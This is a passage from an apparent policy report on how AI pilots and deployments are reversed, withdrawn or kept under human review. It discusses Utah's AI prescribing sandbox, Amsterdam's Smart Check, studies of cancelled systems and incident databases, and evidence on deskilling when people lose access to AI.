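| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
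| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. With no delays beyond the minimum periods, the monthly samples could start on 28 December 2026, about nine months before the pilot ends.

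The 95% test is fairly demanding at first. An AI with a true physician agreement rate of only 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing on 100 prescriptions. The same weakness would be much easier to miss in the third stage. If Nolla issued 200 prescriptions a month, the sample would contain 20, and that AI would score 95% or better in about 39% of months.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a physician who sees the AI's plan first may go along with it. The condition about serious events is an even weaker test, because topical acne drugs seldom cause them. Nolla would probably meet it even if the AI often chose the wrong cream. If none of 500 patients had a serious event, the true rate could still be about one in 170.

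### What would bring the physicians back

The pilot does not advance if it misses a target. According to the FAQ, a company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops issuing prescriptions on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing all of them.

This arrangement is better than most of those described so far, because the reversal doesn't wait for an official to build a case. But it depends on a dramatic event, and the FAQ gives no agreement rate that would send a pilot back a stage. If the agreement rate fell from 96% to 88% over the summer without serious harm to anyone, the office could still end the pilot agreement, as it can at any time, but someone would have to notice the decline and decide to act. The FAQ also sets no conditions for loosening the checks again.

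The company would also need enough physicians. Suppose Nolla has grown to 2,000 prescriptions a month when something goes wrong. Its physicians, who had been reviewing about 200 of them, would suddenly have to review all 2,000. If each prescription needed two physicians, as in the first stage, they would have to do 4,000 reviews, twenty times the earlier workload. If the company couldn't find the staff, it would have to turn patients away. This is tolerable for acne, since patients can see an ordinary doctor and a few weeks' delay is rarely dangerous.

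A clause in the Nolla agreement makes relief more likely to continue after a change in the law than the earlier draft for Doctronic did. Under the draft, if a change in the law affected the agreement and the parties could not agree on a replacement, the agreement ended on the day the law took effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps Nolla's relief in force while the parties negotiate. If they fail, the relief ends on the day of the legal change or the day they "mutually agree" that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. Nolla could therefore gain time by continuing to negotiate, unless the state used its broader power to end the agreement.

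### The medical board's objection

One of these pilots, which went live in Utah in January 2026, uses Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. According to News From The States, they wrote that going ahead without consulting the board "potentially places Utah citizens at risk".

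The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and kept the pilot running. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes the programme as the first in the country to authorise autonomous AI renewals. But at the time a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, so suspending the pilot would have prevented little immediate harm.

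The board's complaint about consultation was harder to answer, and the state has since changed its procedure. A working group from the board now comments on proposals before approval, and outside clinicians review them too. The board still can't stop a pilot. The office that negotiates the agreements also decides whether to end them, and its official aims include protecting the public and fostering innovation.

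Other critics object to where the programme is heading. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice", as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported. On this view, a sandbox exposes patients to a product before anyone has shown that it works, and the product then acquires customers and investors who will defend it when the trial ends.

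Supporters reply that the state relaxes one rule for one company, while malpractice law, privacy law and the duty to insure or self-insure still apply. Nolla cannot ask users to waive its liability for medical harm. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, pointed to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that renewing prescriptions isn't "necessarily a risky or even impressive task".

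Early evidence supports the claim that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the pilots, but it doesn't yet show whether they benefit anyone. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, the office reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analysis rated its disagreements with clinicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, partly because it had postponed most of those measurements until later phases.

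In results for the first five months, the AI again mostly matched physicians. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review.

The office also tightened the terms. The first version of the agreement made Doctronic's AI eligible to work without prior approval after a total of 250 refills. The list had 200 drugs, about the longest in any of these pilots, so that averaged 1.25 refills per drug. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 refills, and the office still has to approve the move. The office removed two drugs from the list, the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. These changes are sensible, and they are easier to make while physicians still check everything.

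Stopping may soon be harder. In October, the state signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test more tools, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A large hospital group that builds a tool into its daily work will find it harder to give up than an acne patient using a phone app.

### Funding in Britain and permits in South Korea

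The best-known statistical evaluation of a sandbox is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche. It studies the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. The regulator admitted firms in groups, which let Cornelli and colleagues compare firms that had joined with firms that had not, before and after entry. They found that, relative to the others, firms that entered went on to raise about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. These firms also had higher survival rates and more patents.

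The comparison is much better than just counting successful graduates. But the regulator selects applicants it considers promising, and no statistical adjustment can fully remove that advantage. The study's explanation, that admission reassures investors and lowers the cost of dealing with the rules, seems plausible.

None of this measures safety or reversibility. A sandbox that reliably closed dangerous products would do worse on survival than one that closed nothing. More capital can also make withdrawal harder, because it gives a firm more staff, more customers and more to lose. The regulator's 2017 review is slightly more relevant. It found that about 90% of firms in the first group had moved towards a wider launch after testing, and that about a third had substantially changed their business model first. So many firms may have gone ahead because the regulator chose them well, or because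 few tests were hard enough to fail.

South Korea's sandbox grants temporary permits when existing law has no suitable standard for a new product. A permit lasts up to two years, and the government can extend it once. The government counted about 630 sandbox approvals in the first three years, from 2019, and reported that it had changed the relevant rules in about 130 of those cases. The total includes exemptions for testing as well as temporary permits. The figures don't show what happened in the remaining cases, which could include products that failed and others still waiting for ministries to act.

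Korean lawmakers also weakened the expiry date. Under an amendment to the law on information technology, a temporary permit that has used up its extension remains valid until the government finishes revising the rules. This keeps firms from having to close because a ministry is slow, but the permit then continues by default, much as a US federal licence does while a renewal application is pending.

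### The welfare model Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model it had developed to identify welfare applications that needed investigation for errors or possible fraud, but the pilot failed. Guo, Geiger and Braun tell the model's history in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

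The developers left obvious characteristics such as nationality and gender out of the model. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than Dutch ones. They reduced the gap by changing the weight given to each past case in training, and the new version looked fair enough to try on real applications.

The live pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered roughly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project late that year, and caseworkers went on assessing applications as before.

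The city could not have learned this from old records alone, because the repair seemed to work when tested on them. That is a good argument for pilots, although the people harmed by this one included applicants who should not have been investigated. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from an early stage.

Ending Smart Check was also relatively easy. The city had spent about half a million euros on it, but no department depended on the model and it had not replaced any caseworkers. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, probably made it riskier for a politician to keep a biased model than to admit that the project had failed.

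Withdrawing MyCity, the New York chatbot that gave business owners unlawful advice, would also have caused little disruption, since owners could still consult the city's website or call its staff. Yet it stayed online until early 2026. City officials had not publicly committed to an error rate that would end the test, so they could treat each bad answer as something to fix.

### What lets a pilot fail

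In the triage example from the theory of reversible choice, almost all of the small pilot's value comes from the hospital's willingness to stop after a bad result. With a withdrawal cost of 5, the pilot is worth 5.6 because the hospital expands the tool only if it is good. If the hospital expanded the tool regardless of the pilot's results, the value would fall to −2.2 (−0.2 for the pilot period and −2 for the full-scale one), which is worse than never starting.

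That willingness has to last once the results arrive, and a comparison group makes the results harder to explain away. Suppose urgent patients waited 20 minutes before the pilot and 16 minutes during it. The vendor will credit the tool. But if waits at the desk without the tool fell to 15 minutes over the same months, perhaps because the winter flu season had ended, the tool may have made things slightly worse. Amsterdam could compare Smart Check with its caseworkers. Nolla's published conditions compare the AI's choices with physicians', but don't compare its patients' skin with that of patients who saw a dermatologist.

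The hospital also needs to set its stopping threshold before it sees any results. Otherwise its managers can respond to a bad month by extending the trial, as France did with its video surveillance software. Nolla's 95% rule for advancing can hold the AI at its current stage, but reversal would need a separate threshold. For example, the hospital could return to full review if agreement falls below 92% over the last 200 checked prescriptions. Using a fixed number of checked cases would avoid monthly samples that are too small to be informative.

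A strict limit will sometimes stop a good tool by chance, while a loose one will let a bad tool continue. Since a temporary return to full review is much less disruptive than closing the pilot, it makes sense to use a strict limit to trigger that review and require stronger evidence for closure. California's regulator had a similar intermediate option when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Whoever judges the results should have nothing to gain from expanding the pilot. A vendor wants the sale, and an office that approved a pilot may not want to admit a mistake. Utah now plans to use outside auditors and academic health organisations, which helps if they see the raw decisions rather than the company's summary. Independence isn't strictly necessary, though, since Amsterdam's own government commissioned Smart Check, tested it and abandoned it. Independence matters more where politicians have less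 to fear from a bad result.

Somebody has to keep the fallback running during the pilot, even though this makes the trial look expensive. A hospital that pays for both nurses and software to do the same work will see no savings, and its finance director will ask why the nurses are still there. But if the hospital reassigns them to improve the figures, the pilot will look cheaper while becoming more expensive to stop.

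| | Smart Check | MyCity chatbot | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Caseworkers | None announced | Physicians' decisions |
| Grounds for stopping | Unequal error rates and no gain over caseworkers | No announced error limit | A serious event restores full physician review |
| Main source of evidence | The city's own tests | Reporters | Company reports, with outside audits |
| Fallback | Caseworkers | City website and staff | Telehealth physicians and ordinary doctors |
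| Outcome | Ended after a three-month live trial | Withdrawn after more than two years | Due to run until October 2027 |

MyCity kept running even though it had a good fallback, so a fallback alone doesn't make officials stop a deployment. It makes stopping easier, while the comparison and the threshold make it harder to justify continuing.

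## Studies of cancelled systems and AI incidents

Amsterdam's Smart Check and New York's chatbot are well documented because reporters covered them. Researchers have also collected larger sets of such cases to learn why organisations give up AI systems. Four of these collections show fairly well how public disputes over AI end, but they can't show how often organisations withdraw harmful systems.

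### Four collections and their definitions

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, listed 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched media reports and government documents. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

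In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms. In 24 cases an organisation abandoned the algorithm, and in the other 16 it was still in use. They chose cases with enough public documentation to build a timeline, drew them from varied fields, and stopped adding cases once new ones produced no new themes.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI controversies. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" in the field that records how the organisation responded. Of the 143 matches, 91 were cases of abandonment. They also surveyed people who work on AI systems and received 28 usable responses.

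Perez started from reported harms in the AI Incident Database. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

| Collection | Starting point | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues | Cancellations by public bodies | A pause, a cancellation or a ban, including bans before use |
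| Johnson and colleagues | Campaigns against harmful algorithms | A decision to stop developing or using the algorithm in at least one place |
| Chappidi and Singh | Database entries that mention stopping | An end to development or use, unless the system later returned |
| Perez | Reported harms | An interruption of the system, but not a withdrawal after the harm was complete |

The same event can therefore count in one collection and not in another. Chappidi and Singh left out a case in which Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol, a system that predicts where crime will occur, as abandoned because some police departments dropped it, although dozens of others had contracts for it.

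### Recorded reasons and the stage reached

Redden and colleagues recorded every reason that seemed to contribute to a cancellation, so one system can appear in several rows.

| Reason | Systems (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Agency's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
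| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

The reasons total 147, or about 2.4 per system. Some categories are broader than their names suggest. Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing, not lawsuits. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason, but an agency accused of discrimination might well find it easier to announce that a tool did not work.

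| Stage when the public body stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| Development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium before use | 18 |

Agencies had already implemented 31 (72%) of the 43 cancelled systems that were not banned before use. Of those 31 cancellations, 17 involved critical media coverage, and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and court cases. In contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate its predictive policing software during a trial, and their review contributed to the state's decision not to adopt it.

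The list is of little use to a hospital that wants to withdraw a triage tool, because more than half of the systems were in policing and law and only one was in health. The categories also don't show how difficult it was to withdraw a system, so an agency that could easily return to human decisions looks the same in the table as one that had to rebuild a department.

### From public complaint to a decision

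Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision by people with authority over an algorithm to stop developing, deploying or using it because of actual or potential harm. Repair means improving the algorithm or the rules for its use while keeping it in operation. For example, after outside researchers found flaws in a model for predicting sepsis, the health software company Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. This was a repair because hospitals still had automated predictions. Correcting the triage tool's scores for older patients would also be a repair, while returning the work to nurses would be abandonment.

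They divide the path to abandonment into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- **Discovery.** People learn that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had used predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change home care for 1,200 patients.
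- **Dissemination.** Critics take their evidence to the press, social media or the street.
- **Dialogue.** The owner responds, sometimes only after a long delay. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an official accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
- **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, abandons it or changes nothing, unless a court or legislature decides first.
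- **Death.** The organisation moves to another arrangement and deals, or fails to deal, with past harm.

Publicity sometimes shortened this process. Oregon's human services department halted a child-welfare prediction tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although its pilot had been running for four years. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho worked about 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement.

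Dependence also seems to have mattered. Owners found stand-alone chatbots easier to abandon than algorithms on which other work depended. When courts ruled that algorithms for allocating care were unlawful, officials had to create a new process quickly, for example by training human assessors. This fits the idea that a maintained fallback makes withdrawal easier. But chatbot users know they are using a chatbot, while people whose benefits an algorithm has cut may not know it exists. Forty selected cases can't separate the effect of dependence from the effect of people knowing about the system.

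Owners that ended a system rarely reopened its earlier decisions. Child-welfare agencies, for example, did not revisit closed investigations. UK exam boards, however, replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. Some products also stayed in use elsewhere. After the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

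### Public cases and insiders' accounts

In the public database that Chappidi and Singh used, organisations abandoned 77 of the 91 systems (85%) after deployment. Survey respondents, by contrast, described 12 abandoned systems, only one of which had reached the deployment stage. The others ended while people were defining the problem, collecting data, or training and evaluating a model. Respondents also described five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had not.

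The reasons differed as much as the timing. The survey column below includes those five continuing systems.

| Type of reason | Database cases (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or resistance from people with a stake in the system | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development problems, such as poor data or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
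| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The paper's text gives slightly different counts for some database categories, such as 48 instead of 45 for feedback, but the pattern is the same.

Much of the difference comes from what outsiders can see. A model that fails an internal test harms nobody outside the company, so no reporter writes about it and it never enters the database. When a deployed system discriminates, its victims can describe what happened to them, but they seldom know whether the system was also running out of money. For example, critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, objected that it produced misinformation, while the university's public statement cited the cost of maintaining it.

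The survey has its own bias, because it relied on volunteers from professional networks, who may not want to describe their own projects as unethical. Both sources could still be roughly right about the systems they cover. The database cases matter more for withdrawal, because cancelling a project before anyone uses it is usually cheap.

### Harms that nobody interrupted

Perez found a stop in only 241 of the 1,213 incidents. Companies and other private institutions accounted for 76 of these stops, agencies and other executive bodies 58, courts 41, platforms or cloud providers 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system the remaining 32.

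The systems in the other 80%, counted as having no stop, did not all stay in use. In 2016, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident counts as having no stop because the collision was already over. This rule is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing in 2018 as a stop, although one of Uber's cars had already killed a pedestrian.

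In most incidents where the AI system was not stopped, either the legal authority or the technology to stop it was missing. Which of the two was more often missing depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

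For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, only five of 35 gaps were legal. Perez did not plan these breakdowns of the data in advance and calls them exploratory.

A legal gap means the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. Perez's example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Courts kept using it after researchers and litigants had challenged its accuracy and racial bias. A technical gap usually means no technology could have interrupted the harm in time, as when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry in 2016. Eighteen of the 51 technical gaps for physical harm involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A company can switch off a chatbot but may be unable to detect a dangerous conversation in time to intervene. The technical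 figures are therefore more relevant to emergency stops than to taking a system out of use.

The two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately from up to eight reports. They agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. Agreement on what stopped the system was high partly because most incidents had no stop. The kappa of 0.46 implies that two coders assigning labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on that question about 63% of the time.

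Perez settled the disagreements by reviewing cases personally, applying fixed rules and using a default that worked against the article's argument. After a check of 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, Perez changed the coding of five. The 24 were chosen because they were difficult, so the true error rate is probably lower than one in five, but the check shows that both models can make the same mistake. The no-stop rate was also 83% among the 677 incidents that the models had coded identically, so disagreement between them does not explain the main result.

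The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable. The models often classified cases differently when operators could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. One model could label such a case an available stop and the other a missing legal power. The rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps has an even larger effect. At least one model's explanation cited this rule in 404 of the 506 legal gaps, as calculated from Perez's counts. Excluding those cases would leave 102 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, though many of the 404 might still count as legal gaps under any sensible rule.

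### The systems missing from the record

Lists of cancellations leave out the systems that stayed in use, so they can't show which circumstances make withdrawal more likely. Media investigations contributed to 24 of the 61 cancellations that Redden and colleagues found. Suppose 200 similar harmful systems stayed in use. If the press had investigated 78 of them, about the same share as among the cancelled systems, the chance of cancellation would be about 23% with or without an investigation. If the press had investigated only 10, the chance would be 71% with an investigation and 16% without. The list is compatible with both scenarios. Finding cases by searching media reports also makes press coverage look more common among cancellations than it is.

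The 16 continuing systems that Johnson and colleagues included are a useful contrast, but 24 out of 40 is not a success rate because the researchers picked well-documented campaigns. Incident databases include many systems that continued, but only those for which someone reported a harm.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. News-based databases favour dramatic events reported in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that these databases also over-represent large companies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that harms that build up gradually rarely appear, because the databases define an incident as a single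 event. For example, they could easily miss a triage tool that scored older patients slightly too low for two years.

The records omit harmful systems that continue unnoticed, which makes the true withdrawal rate lower than the recorded one, and quiet withdrawals, which make it higher. The recorded rate also varies with how withdrawal is defined. Under 5% of the entries that Chappidi and Singh searched involved abandonment, while Perez found a stop in 20% of incidents. Neither figure is the chance that an organisation will withdraw a harmful system.

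*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses the same database as Perez to compare similar incidents with and without a public response from the organisations responsible. The database's editors had tagged responses to only 48 of 962 incidents. Many incidents involving large technology companies had few or no responses, even though it was well known who was responsible. Comparing similar cases is sensible, but the database covers only reported incidents, and a company can apologise without withdrawing anything.

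### A comparison that would estimate the chance of withdrawal

To estimate that chance, researchers would need to list systems when they enter use, before anyone knows which will cause harm. They would then test every system, or a random sample, by the same standard and follow both the harmful and harmless ones for a fixed period.

Suppose 400 hospitals each install one triage tool, and an audit finds 80 of them harmful. Within two years, the hospitals withdraw 20 of the 80 harmful tools (25%) and 32 of the other 320 (10%). Hospitals drop good tools too, perhaps to save money, so a response to harm can explain at most the difference of 15 percentage points. A list of cancellations would include the 52 withdrawn tools but omit the 60 harmful ones still in use.

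The audit could change the result, because an auditor who found a dangerous tool would have to tell the hospital, which might then withdraw it sooner. Researchers could avoid this by auditing stored records after the two years had passed. They could also test whether a fallback makes withdrawal more likely by comparing hospitals with harmful tools that had kept triage nurses with those that had not.

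Medical devices come closest to having the necessary records, because companies need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* followed 950 AI devices and found that 60 (6.3%) were recalled. It estimates that about 3% of devices are recalled within a year of clearance and about 8% within five years. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports a similar figure, 43 of 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall. These rates cover all devices, not only harmful ones, and nobody tested every device to find out how many were harmful. A recall can also end in a repair, as it did for Tesla's Autosteer.

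The US government's inventory of its own AI could be another starting point. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Researchers could follow each use from year to year and count those that agencies mark as retired. They would have to save every edition, since OMB requires agencies to list a retired use only once. They would also need separate evidence of which uses had done harm.

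## What happens when people lose access to AI

Researchers measure dependence on AI by studying how people's work changes when they lose access to it, either because the researchers take it away or because of an outage or a ban. Records of retired systems don't show how well people coped afterwards.

Patients may wait longer after a hospital switches off its AI triage tool for three possible reasons. The nurses may need a few days to readjust to the old routine, they may have lost some of their ability to spot a very sick patient, or they may be able to do the work but dislike it and put it off. The disruption to routine passes, and it passes sooner if the hospital gives notice or has a substitute ready. Lost skill returns only with practice. Reluctance depends on incentives, so managers may have to pay nurses for the extra effort or put up with complaints. A single test straight after the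 switch-off can't show which of these is the cause.

### Experiments that take AI away

The best-known experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and some had no AI.

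*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI access. The tutor group only matched the students without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

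These students were still learning the skill, so they had not lost it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, distinguishes this "never-skilling" from the deskilling of people who were once competent. At the hospital, never-skilling would affect new nurses who have only worked with the triage tool. They would need full training before the hospital withdrew the tool, while their older colleagues might need only a refresher.

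Adults can do worse on their own after a few minutes of using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials in which some people could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions, then lost access without warning before the last three questions.

| Last three questions | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
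|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, they tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Participants in that trial who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65% of the questions, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose how to use the AI, but it fits the school results.

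Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to erase an adult's knowledge of fractions. The other group had practised more, which would explain part of the gap. Motivation may also explain some of it, since pay did not depend on correct answers and skipping carried no penalty. A nurse with a sick patient has a much better reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

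*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask. The study also found that people's performance with AI overstated what they could then do alone, which is more useful to know when planning a withdrawal. A hospital that judged its nurses by their work with an AI triage tool would probably overestimate how well they could work without it.

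Other experiments have found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to diagnose a problem later answered questions about it without AI. They did no worse than people who had worked alone, and less educated participants did modestly better. The questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the experiment doesn't show that they could solve a new one. *When AI performs, what remains?* also cites customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gains during system outages, so some of them had evidently learned from the tool.

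### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The most discussed evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

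The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, concludes that exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. It mentions that the centres randomly assigned procedures to AI or no AI, but this allows a fair comparison only between AI and non-AI procedures in the later period. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from comparing the earlier period with the later one, and other things also changed between them.

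The biggest change was probably in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer growths to find. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients, and nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking.

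Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. An unusually good three months will often be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further criticism, that the average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, although it did drop from 0.54 to 0.43.

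Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, working AI should have made up for much of the loss. The patients may therefore have changed, the AI may not have helped much, or doctors may have been looking less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of withdrawing AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

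| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI afterwards | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) | 27.2% (AI removed) | 36.3% (AI removed) |

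Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the two periods without AI in either group. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors still use AI for other patients and fading once AI is withdrawn. If so, the effect is closer to a lapse of attention than to a lasting loss of skill, and withdrawing AI completely could be safer than switching frequently between working with and without it.

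The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of experience by the final period, which could have hidden a loss. Together, the two studies make a large, permanent loss after a short exposure look unlikely, but they provide little evidence about doctors who have used AI for a decade.

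### Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy's block on ChatGPT is the best-studied sudden loss of access to AI. The country's data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns for about four weeks from the start of April 2023. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) noted that there were no reliable figures on how widely people used it.

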